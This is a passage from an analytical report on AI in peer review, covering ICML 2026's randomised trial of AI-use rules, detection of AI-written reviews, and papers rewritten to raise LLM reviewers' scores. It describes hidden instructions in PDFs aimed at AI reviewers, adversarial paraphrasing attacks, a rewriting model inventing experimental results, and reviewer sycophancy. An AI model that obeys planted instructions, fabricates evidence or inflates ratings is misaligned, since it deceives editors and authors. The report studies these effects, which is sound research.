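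The study does not test whether a model can score papers, because rapidPeer's reviewers write advice for the author and are told not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. Turner (2026) writes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the result is about improving papers, and that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

A language model can find a paper's weaknesses about as well as a human reviewer and still be much worse at scoring it. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings were 2.5 points too high, but it raised about half of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found between them. A single human reviewer raised about a quarter of those found by the others. GPT-5's advantage came partly from writing far more, with a median of 36 separate points per review compared with 11 for human reviewers, and it mostly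 disappeared once Fichtl and colleagues allowed for length.

In an example from Guo, four models reviewed a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026. All four identified the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but their ratings were 4, 4, 3 and 2.

Human experts also judged AI comments one by one in an evaluation published with CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool from Carnegie Mellon University. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The AI win at Harvard was nearly total, but this result is still impressive because GPT-5.2 was compared with the best of several reviewers.

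The largest real deployment was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. These reviews contained comments but seem to have carried no numerical rating, so the pilot can't show whether the model would have inflated scores. The comments could still have influenced decisions, because area chairs could read them before deciding. In Guo's experiment, replacing one version's critique with another's was enough to turn most of the favourable verdicts into rejections.

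## ICML 2026: a randomised trial of rules on AI use

At ICLR, reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway. In 2026, ICML avoided this problem by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to one of two rules on AI use. Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026.

Random assignment makes the two groups of reviewers similar on average in everything, including leniency, except the rule they are given. Reviewers can still break their rule, so the trial measures a *policy effect*, the difference made by assigning reviewers to a rule, whether or not they follow it. Kim and colleagues left rule-breakers in their original group. Moving them would have undone the similarity between the groups, because reviewers who ignore a ban on AI probably differ from those who respect it.

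### The two rules

The strict rule banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through a tool such as a web search or a spelling checker. The permissive rule let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

ICML also suggested a workflow for reviewers under the permissive rule. They would first read the paper and ask a model about unfamiliar mathematics or related work. Then, without the model, they would write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses, their overall judgement and the three main reasons for it. Finally, they would use the model to polish the text. Reviewers who worked this way would reach a verdict without the model's opinion, so there is little reason to expect them to give higher scores.

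Authors could insist on the strict rule, and did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the strict rule, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. The organisers followed these choices and randomised only the papers and reviewers for which both rules were acceptable.

### Randomising papers and reviewers

To compare papers, ICML took the 16,877 whose authors allowed the permissive rule and switched a random 10% of them (1,686) to the strict rule. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive rule.

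The comparison of reviewers included only those who accepted either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. ICML assigned 1,008 of them to the strict rule and 912 to the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues compared scores on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

The comparison of papers is much larger, but the two groups of papers differ in their reviewers as well as in the rule. All the reviewers of a switched paper worked under the strict rule, and many of them had asked for it. Judging by the total numbers of reviews, roughly three-fifths of the other papers' reviews came from reviewers under the permissive rule, many of whom had asked for that one. If people who like using AI are more or less generous than people who avoid it, that difference affects the result. The comparison of reviewers doesn't have this problem, because everyone in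 it was willing to work under either rule.

Reviewers of the same paper can read each other's reviews before they settle on a final score, which may pull their scores together and hide a small difference.

Area chairs could not see which rule a reviewer was following, so they could not give reviews written under the permissive rule less weight.

### Almost no difference in scores or acceptance

The table shows the results for papers.

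| | Switched to the strict rule | Kept under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Neither scores (p = 0.47) nor decisions (p = 0.56) differed significantly between the rules. The published test statistic implies that scores were 0.014 points higher under the permissive rule (95% confidence interval −0.023 to +0.051).

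The difference was even smaller in the comparison of reviewers, where those under the permissive rule scored the same papers 0.002 points higher (interval −0.067 to +0.071). The upper limit is equivalent to about one reviewer in 14 giving an extra point. Allowing reviewers in the trial to use AI for understanding and polishing therefore raised scores by very little, if at all.

ICML had announced that its chairs would monitor scores under both rules and compensate for any systematic difference. Compensation could have hidden an effect on acceptance, but average scores under the two rules were so close that there was almost nothing to compensate for.

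Kim and colleagues also looked at 12,297 papers under the permissive rule that had exactly four reviewers, and grouped them by how many of the four could use AI. Scores and decisions were similar whether none, some or all of the reviewers could. ICML did not randomise how many of a paper's reviewers could use AI, so this check is weaker than the main comparisons, but it includes the largest possible contrast, between papers where no reviewer could use AI and papers where all four could.

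The clearest difference was in length. Reviews of papers under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and in the comparison of reviewers, reviews under that rule were 199 characters longer. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive rule slightly higher in the comparison of papers, perhaps partly because they were longer, but not in the comparison of reviewers.

### Many reviewers broke the rules

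In July 2026, Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for the conference or overseen reviews. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the strict rule, 22.5% admitted using a model. Of the 425 under the permissive rule, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule explicitly banned.

Some of these banned uses could easily affect a score. Among reviewers under the permissive rule, 24.2% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The rule didn't mention using a model to check technical correctness, which 40.7% did. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure which uses were allowed. One said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

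The survey probably understates how often reviewers broke the rules. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the organisers excluded those ICML had already caught. Reviewers with a top award were also overrepresented, but weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

Kim and colleagues therefore ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers. It labelled 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict rule, which banned AI use completely, and 35.4% under the permissive rule. So the ban changed behaviour, but about half of the reviews written under it still seemed to contain AI text.

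This is more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using AI under the ban. Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI, so false alarms probably don't explain the difference. It could partly be because some reviewers lied or forgot, or because many rule-breakers were not in the survey. Some reviewers may also have used a grammar checker that now rewrites sentences with a language model, without thinking of it as AI.

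*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML enforced the strict rule. The conference hid instructions in each PDF that told a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. ICML deleted the 795 reviews it found that broke the rule, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had written such reviews.

The same trap flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive rule, nearly twice the 1.5% under the strict rule, but ICML took no action against the permissive group's flagged reviews. Deleting flagged reviews from only the strict group made the two groups slightly unequal. If flagged reviews had inflated scores, removing them from the strict group would have widened the gap between the groups, so the deletions can't explain why the trial found almost no gap.

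### From the effect of the rule to the effect of AI

A rule on AI use can have almost no effect on average scores even if using AI has a large effect, because the rule changes what only some reviewers do. In the comparison of reviewers, Pangram found AI text in about 52% of reviews under the strict rule and 65% under the permissive rule, so only about 13 reviews in 100 changed. If AI had added half a point to each of those 13, the average would have risen by about 0.065 points, and the trial can't rule out a rise of that size.

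Kim and colleagues do not estimate the effect of AI use itself, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

$$\text{effect per affected review} = \frac{\text{policy effect on the average score}}{\text{change in the share of reviews with AI text}}$$

This assumes that the rule affects scores only through AI use that Pangram can detect. The table applies the formula to both comparisons.

| Comparison | Policy effect on the score | Rise in reviews with detected AI text | Implied effect per affected review |
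|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | −0.067 to +0.071 | 12.8 percentage points | −0.52 to +0.55 |
| Papers | −0.023 to +0.051 | 21.8 percentage points | −0.11 to +0.23 |

The second row is based on the share of human-written reviews, which was 58.8% for switched papers and 37.0% for the others. Its range is narrower, but it also relies on reviewers who like AI and reviewers who avoid it being equally generous. Both ranges are calculated as if the change in AI use were known exactly, although Kim and colleagues estimated it from samples. For the comparison of reviewers, the true rise in AI use could plausibly be between about 7 and 19 percentage points. At 7 points, the range in the first row would be nearly twice as wide.

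The ICLR gaps of 0.14 and 0.25 points are equivalent to about 0.08 and 0.14 points at ICML, after adjusting for the spread of papers' average scores at each conference. Both values are well inside both ranges, so the trial doesn't contradict the ICLR estimates. It estimates the effect of the rule precisely but the effect of AI use only loosely.

The comparison of reviewers had almost no chance of detecting effects of this size. If AI use adds 0.14 points and the rule changes 12.8% of reviews, average scores should differ by about 0.018 points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 27,000 papers with a review from each group, and detecting the smaller ICLR estimate would take about 87,000. Both exceed the total submitted to ICML, and Kim and colleagues had only 940.

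The trial can rule out some larger effects. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o rated papers 1.62 points higher than humans did, or about 0.9 points on ICML's scale. If the reviewers whose behaviour the rule changed had copied ratings that lenient, the trial would have found a difference.

### Is the range too wide?

The assumption behind the calculation is probably not quite true. A reviewer under the permissive rule might ask a model to explain a proof, then write the review alone. Pangram would label that review human-written, but the explanation could still have changed the score. Pangram also labels most polished reviews "human", so the rule almost certainly changed more reviewers' use of AI than the 12.8 points reflect. Dividing by a larger number would give a narrower range.

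The survey suggests a much larger change, from 22.5% to 91.5%, or 69 points. Dividing the result for reviewers by 0.69 gives a range of about −0.10 to +0.10. This range would include the smaller ICLR estimate of 0.08 but not the larger one of 0.14.

However, 69 points is very likely too high for the randomised reviewers. Many survey respondents under the strict rule had asked for that rule, and they presumably followed it more often than reviewers who were randomly assigned to it. Pangram also found AI text in 51.8% of the strict group's reviews. If those labels are right, AI use can't have been more than 48.2 points higher under the permissive rule, even if every reviewer in that group used AI. With a difference of 48.2 points, the range would be about −0.14 to +0.15, which just includes the larger ICLR estimate.

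The two calculations also concern different things. Most of the extra AI use in the survey was probably polishing and asking questions about the paper, which the permissive rule allowed. The average effect across all uses could be close to zero even if AI-drafted reviews had inflated scores.

### Reviewers whom the rule didn't affect

The calculation applies only to reviewers who use AI when a conference allows it and stop when it doesn't. The larger group who used AI despite the ban would have used it under either rule, so any inflation in their scores raises both averages and doesn't affect the difference between them.

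Reviewers who ignore the ban may well be the ones who inflate scores most. Someone who respects a ban is probably also more likely to respect the rule against delegating judgement. Someone who has a model write the whole review breaks even the permissive rule, so they have little reason to behave differently under the ban. The trial is therefore a good test of allowing polishing but a poor test of fully generated reviews.

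The comparison of reviewers also left out the third of them who preferred the permissive rule. Pangram labelled 29.0% of their reviews human-written, compared with 37.0% for reviewers who had accepted either rule and worked under the permissive one. The effect of AI could differ for reviewers who rely on it more.

Reviewers' own accounts of AI use are more favourable than the trial's results. Among those who used a model, 76.2% said it improved their reviews and 57.2% said it made them more confident in their evaluations. In the comparison of reviewers, however, confidence differed by only 0.004 points between the rules, and area chairs rated the reviews about equally. The rules changed AI use only slightly, so the trial could have missed real benefits, just as it could have missed inflated scores. But the self-reports alone are weak evidence, because people often overestimate how much AI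 helps them.

### A tighter limit on acceptance

The trial's acceptance results are harder to reconcile with ICLR. The acceptance rate was half a percentage point higher under the strict rule, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.2 points either way, so the permissive rule could have raised a paper's chance of acceptance by at most about 1.7 points.

Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that one AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points at ICLR 2024. ICML papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so a rise of 21.8 percentage points in the share of reviews with AI text means about 0.8 more of these reviews per paper. If each had the same effect as at ICLR, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 2.6 percentage points, which is above the upper limit of the trial's estimate.

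The two results are compatible, since the ICLR estimate could be as low as 0.3 and the studies used different detectors. But the trial is another reason to think the true effect is smaller than 3.1 points.

### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

An earlier randomised study, at ICLR 2025, tested a more limited use of AI. Reviewers wrote their reviews and chose their scores before a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on some of the reviews. The organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality*).

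The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. It listed vague comments that needed more detail, parts of the paper that the reviewer seemed to have missed, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the feedback cited the paper's existing results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

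Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback led to more revisions. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure doesn't describe revised reviews in general, because the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.

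On average, scores changed no more in the feedback group than in the control group, either before or during the discussion with authors. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval calculated from the numbers of papers is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so a modest increase in acceptance remains possible.

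The system was also designed not to comment on the verdict. It did not see the reviewer's scores and was instructed to ignore any comment that mentioned a rating. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar therefore consider the lack of an effect on acceptance consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against papers. The result suggests that AI can help rewrite a review without inflating its score when the reviewer has already chosen one, but it doesn't show what happens when the reviewer uses AI before choosing a score.

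Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reviews raised their ratings more during the discussion than those who did not. The randomised groups had similar score changes, so this difference is more likely to arise because conscientious reviewers both revise their reviews and respond to authors' arguments than because following AI advice makes reviewers more generous. Self-selection of this kind could also distort the ICLR comparisons of AI-assisted and human reviews.

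### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that could measure AI use more directly. For each paper, a participating reviewer is randomly assigned to work without AI, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. The model runs inside OpenReview, which records every question and answer. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing whether or how the reviewer used AI.

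Because the draw is separate for each paper, the same person can review one paper with AI and another without it. Researchers could then compare the same reviewer's work with and without AI, which neither the ICLR studies nor the ICML trial could do. They could also see from the logs whether a reviewer asked only about background concepts or asked for a list of weaknesses, instead of guessing from the finished text.

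The experiment covers only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, and the reviewers who would have a model write a whole review may be the least willing to have their prompts recorded. Reviewers assigned to work without AI could open ChatGPT in another window, which would again shrink the difference between the groups. No results seem to have been published as of early December 2026.

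## Papers rewritten to please AI reviewers

The experiments at ICML and NeurIPS change how reviewers use language models. Authors can adapt too, by writing papers that these models will score highly. Raising a paper's score this way without improving the research is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

To see why authors might do it, add a term $T$ to the earlier formula for a paper's score:

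$$M = G + T + \text{noise}.$$

Here $T$ is whatever a reviewer likes about a paper other than its quality $G$, such as confident wording. A new experiment that raises $G$ can take weeks, while a rewrite that raises $T$ takes minutes. Human reviewers have tastes too, but these differ, and an author can't ask them to score draft after draft. An author can have a language model score any number of drafts, and several reviewers may use the same model.

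Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which conferences treat as misconduct. Rewriting is harder to police because it looks like ordinary editing.

### Rewriting the whole paper

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, at about $0.25 each. Three models then scored both versions of each paper. The rewritten versions scored 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale, averaged across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model.

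Baumann and colleagues regard the increase in scores as gaming because nobody ran new experiments. The rewriting model received an AI review of the paper and instructions to address its criticisms. When the researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found mostly changes of style, but the model had added invented results for an experiment that nobody had run to one paper and a theorem without a proof to another.

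The 0.45 therefore probably mixes several effects. Part of it may reward fabricated evidence, which could also fool a human reviewer. Another part may be deserved, because a model can clarify a passage that confused the first reviewer. The study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a stricter experiment by Yang and colleagues, who kept the scientific evidence fixed and changed only how the papers presented it. Scores from three reviewing models still rose by an average of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale, and some criticisms disappeared even though the papers still had those limitations.

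### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only each paper's abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main test used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research. The changes raised ratings on a 10-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Each paper took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

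These averages cover only the successes, which were about 38% of the papers. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain over all papers was about 0.50 points with Gemini and 0.33 with GPT, close to the result for whole papers. A paper counted as a success if any of three kinds of rewrite raised its rating significantly at the 5% level. Under that rule, chance alone could produce successes for up to 14% of papers, well below the observed 38%, so the effect is real. But averaging only the significant results exaggerates its size.

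The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. A clearer abstract can legitimately help a reviewer understand a paper, but it is hard to see how rewriting the abstract could make the same methods sounder.

Weak papers gained the most. Among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, rewriting succeeded for more than half, and those successes gained at least 1.25 points on average. Among borderline papers, it succeeded for fewer than 30%, with an average gain of about 0.75 points. If failures are counted as zero, these figures imply average gains of about 0.6 and 0.2 points, so rewriting would bring weak papers roughly 0.4 points closer to borderline ones. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because the original AI rating was used both to group the papers and to measure their gains. A paper that got a low first rating by chance would tend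 to rise anyway. Averaging eight reviews per paper keeps this bias fairly small.

The method worked less well on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. It succeeded on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, provides the clearest evidence that paraphrasing guided by an AI reviewer's scores raises them more than rewording alone. On ICLR's review form, ordinary paraphrases of the abstract raised the average AI score from 4.2 to 4.6. Paraphrases guided by the reviewing model's scores raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote them. Three PhD students compared 64 of these score-guided abstracts with the originals and rated them 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2 for preserving the meaning, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. Kaneko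 included only papers with low initial AI scores, so some increase was likely anyway, but this should affect both kinds of paraphrase.

When a different model scored the rewritten abstracts, about a third to three-fifths of the gain remained, and the rest was specific to one model. The remaining gain could reflect clearer writing or a bias that the models share.

### Confidence and caution

AI reviewers seem to share a tendency to give cautiously worded papers lower scores. *Style over Substance?* had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. All six reviewing models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. With this reviewer, 21% of papers passed the acceptance threshold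 only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

An author would gain less than these figures suggest. The cautious versions scored significantly below the original papers with all six models, but the confident versions scored significantly above them with only two. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the experiment mainly shows a penalty for unusually heavy hedging.

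Hedging also affects a paper's content, because "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that editing by language models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays, which is another reason to doubt that rewrites preserve a paper's content.

More confident wording can't fully explain why rewriting raises scores. In Baumann and colleagues' whole-paper experiment, scores rose even though the rewrites contained 78% more hedging words than the passages they replaced. The rewrites also contained 45% more words of emphasis.

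The models showed no significant preference between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English. The two versions were probably different enough for a preference to show, because when the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give weight to style, it preferred the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as the other. The researchers also cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers mark down non-native English, so the models may be fairer than people here.

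### Papers written by a model

*LLM-REVal* tested papers written entirely by models. It paired 100 human-written ICLR papers with papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. The DeepSeek models ran no experiments and predicted the results instead. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. Three other models or model versions then reviewed both sets on a scale from 1 to 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold.

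| Reviewing model | Average score, human-written | Average score, model-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The model-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher. The gap was smallest with Gemini, but acceptance still differed by 24 percentage points, probably because many scores were close to 6. GPT-5.5 gave the DeepSeek papers a larger advantage than DeepSeek's own newer model did, so a bias towards prose from the same model family doesn't fully explain the result.

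Human judges did not share the preference. On the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper, they chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the model-written one in 10, with three ties. Judges with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer the human-written papers. Human reviewers can be fooled too, since a third of the judgements favoured a paper with made-up results.

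Light use of a model also raised scores. When a model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Not every study finds that AI reviewers favour AI papers. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI scientists, reports that AI-generated submissions received lower AI scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers, though the AI-generated submissions may have been worse. Sharma and colleagues studied real ICLR reviews and also found no clear evidence of special favour for AI-assisted papers.

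Authors could also choose topics that AI reviewers score higher. *LLM-REVal* found that AI reviewers scored papers mainly about failures, risks or limitations of AI 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers on new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. If authors noticed this and avoided such topics, AI reviewers would affect which research people do as well as how they describe it.

### Would rewriting work on a real committee?

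None of these experiments put rewritten papers before a real committee. Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead area chairs to accept weaker papers, but they did not test this.

At most conferences a person chooses the rating, which limits how much a paper can gain from being rewritten to please AI reviewers. Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated. If all of those reviewers had copied a model's rating, and rewriting had raised that rating by 0.45 points, the average paper would have gained about 0.09 points on a scale whose steps are two points apart. The real gain would probably be much smaller because, judging by their scores, few of those reviewers copied a model's rating.

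Rewriting could also help a paper by changing the comments an AI reviewer writes. In an example from Li and colleagues, the AI review of the rewritten paper lists fewer weaknesses than the review of the original. A human reviewer who asks a model for weaknesses and then chooses the rating might therefore give a higher one. But a reviewer who reads the paper may notice the invented results or dislike the prose. Human reviewers at ICLR gave AI-assisted papers lower ratings. The AI text may not be the cause, but those ratings give authors little reason to expect a benefit from it.

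The risk is greater where language models screen papers before people do. At Agents4Science, three language models reviewed each submission, and only papers that scored above 4.0 went on to human experts. At such a venue, a half-point difference in score could determine whether any person reads the paper.

The experiments also did not include the newest models, many of which Guo found harsher than human reviewers. A harsh model can still have biases that authors could exploit, so Guo's finding doesn't show that the newer models are harder to game.

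### Feedback that improves the work

Authors can use the same technology to find real mistakes. Google's Gemini-based Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit. Google first tried it at STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, where it found calculation and logic errors, according to Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. Authors at ICML 2026, NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027 could then use it. Reviewers and area chairs at ICML and ICLR could not see the feedback.

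About 4,500 papers went through PAT, an AI paper assistant, before the ICML deadline. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report on 869 survey responses from authors. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said they ran new experiments because of the feedback.

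If the reports are accurate, these authors raised $G$ and not just $T$. A gap in a proof exists regardless of how a model rates the prose, and other mathematicians can check the repair. A new experiment can even undermine the paper's main claim.

ICLR's rules also make the tool poorly suited to gaming reviews. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that each paper could go through the tool only once, so authors could not use it to compare successive drafts. They could still do so with an ordinary chatbot.

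The survey is weak evidence of how much papers improved. The 869 responses amount to about 19% of the papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. At most about 270 respondents reported new experiments, although the number among all users is probably higher. Nobody seems to have checked whether the repaired gaps were real errors. The organisers suggest that such feedback makes acceptance more likely but give no acceptance figures.

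In the same survey, 87.3% of respondents said the tool had made their paper clearer. This is harder to interpret than a repaired proof, because text revised to suit Gemini may not be clearer to a human reader. If the reviewer also uses Gemini, the paper may benefit from those revisions anyway.

### How to tell improvement from fitting

A higher AI score doesn't show whether a revised paper is better or only tailored to the AI reviewer, since both raise the score. *AiraXiv* reports that resubmitted papers generally got higher AI scores than their first versions and takes this as a sign of better quality, while Baumann and colleagues take a similar increase as proof of gaming.

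*LLM-REVal* checked more directly whether revisions fixed the problems that a reviewer stopped mentioning. It examined 22 papers that a model had revised in response to AI reviews. Of the criticisms missing from the second reviews, 174 could be addressed by changing the text, and the revisions had addressed 81 of these (46.55%). Another 56 missing criticisms asked for things that rewriting could not supply, such as new baselines. Some criticisms would probably have disappeared even if the papers had not changed, because AI reviews vary from run to run. Reviewing the original papers twice would show how many.

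Wang and colleagues describe the opposite test, in which Dycke and Gurevych damaged papers to see whether their scores fell. Starting from 133 accepted papers, they made 391 edits that broke a critical link in a paper's scientific support and 540 harmless edits. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. If damaging a paper's reasoning hardly changes its score, a higher score after a rewrite is little evidence that the reasoning improved.

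Comparing AI feedback with human reviews is a way to check it without relying on a model's judgment. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) did this for 20 computer architecture submissions and found that the AI raised a significant fraction of the human reviewers' concerns. This suggests that at least some AI feedback is about problems that matter to people, but it doesn't show that following the feedback improves papers.

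In a randomised trial, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*) took 31,020 preprints and sent AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. The feedback raised the number of revised versions in the following month by 12.55%, or about one extra revision per 200 papers. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra changes were more often substantive than cosmetic, but the study did not measure whether the papers got better.

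A conference could also offer the Paper Assistant Tool to a random half of the authors who ask for it. With 4,500 papers and the spread of scores at ICML 2026, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a score difference of about 0.06 points on ICML's 6-point scale. Experts could also compare the submitted version with the earlier draft without knowing which was which, and check any repaired proofs. If scores rose only among reviewers who used AI, the revisions had probably fitted the papers to what a model rates highly. If scores rose among reviewers who didn't use AI, that would suggest a real improvement, especially if the experts also preferred the new versions.

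## Possible reasons why AI-assisted reviews score higher

AI-assisted reviews may score higher because the model raises scores or because the reviewers who use it are already lenient. A ban on AI would remove the model's effect but would not make those reviewers stricter.

It is easy to set aside one possibility, that AI reviews go to better papers. Comparisons within papers had already excluded it for ICLR 2024 and 2025, but Pangram's 0.3-point gap for ICLR 2026 was an average over all reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* took about 9,000 papers from that conference that each had one fully AI-generated review and one fully human one, according to Pangram's labels. The AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, so the gap is just as large on the same papers. (The abstract puts it at "a full point", which the paper's own figures don't support.)

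The table lists the remaining explanations and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Weak papers | Strong papers | Would the gap disappear if the same reviewers had no AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to praise | Higher scores | Higher scores | Yes |
| The model avoids extreme ratings | Higher scores | No change or lower scores | Yes |
| The model misses flaws | Higher scores | Little change | Yes |
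| Lenient or rushed reviewers use AI more | Higher scores | Depends on the reviewers | No |
| Polishing softens the text and the rating follows | Higher scores | Little change | Yes |
| Longer reviews carry more weight with area chairs | No effect on scores | No effect on scores | Affects only acceptance |

### A tendency to praise

Emi attributed the higher scores at ICLR 2026 to sycophancy, which is usually attributed to how models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the answers that people prefer. This last step, called preference training, can teach flattery because people like agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of the answer people chose. *How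 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out how preference training can strengthen such a bias.

People who rate peer reviews have a similar bias. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had authors at NeurIPS 2022 rate the reviews of their own papers. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower, on a 7-point scale, than reviews that recommended acceptance, even after the researchers adjusted for length and quality. A model trained on such ratings would learn to write lenient reviews.

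But preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models that had only been trained to imitate example answers already reached at least 92% of the later score. On the benchmark that tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, all three models were most sycophantic before either of the later training steps. None of the benchmarks covers peer review, and large commercial models may differ.

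A bigger problem with the sycophancy explanation is that the user is the reviewer, not the author. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a study of 11 models found that they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Similarly, a reviewer who tells a model that a paper looks weak should get a harsher review, so sycophancy toward reviewers would exaggerate both favorable and unfavorable opinions. For sycophancy to explain higher scores, models must also be kind to authors, perhaps because people who upload a draft for comments have usually written it.

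A general habit of praise doesn't easily explain the higher scores, because it should also help strong papers. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers and close to zero for strong ones, although a paper with an 8 still had room to rise. It also doesn't easily explain why many of the newest models in Guo's study scored papers lower than people did, since their developers presumably still train them on human preferences.

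### Avoiding extreme ratings

Suppose a model moves each rating a fraction $k$ of the way from the human rating $h$ toward some favourite value $c$. The gap between the model's rating and the human one is then

$$k\,(c-h).$$

If a model avoids extreme ratings by pulling scores toward some value $c$, papers that people rate below $c$ gain and papers they rate above it lose. These gains and losses cancel out if $c$ equals the average human rating, so the model inflates the average only if $c$ is higher than that.

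Some models give nearly the same average score to weak and strong papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. When the models were given only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. In the formula, $k$ is above 0.9 and $c$ is about 7, so clear rejections gained about 3.7 points and clear acceptances about 0.3.

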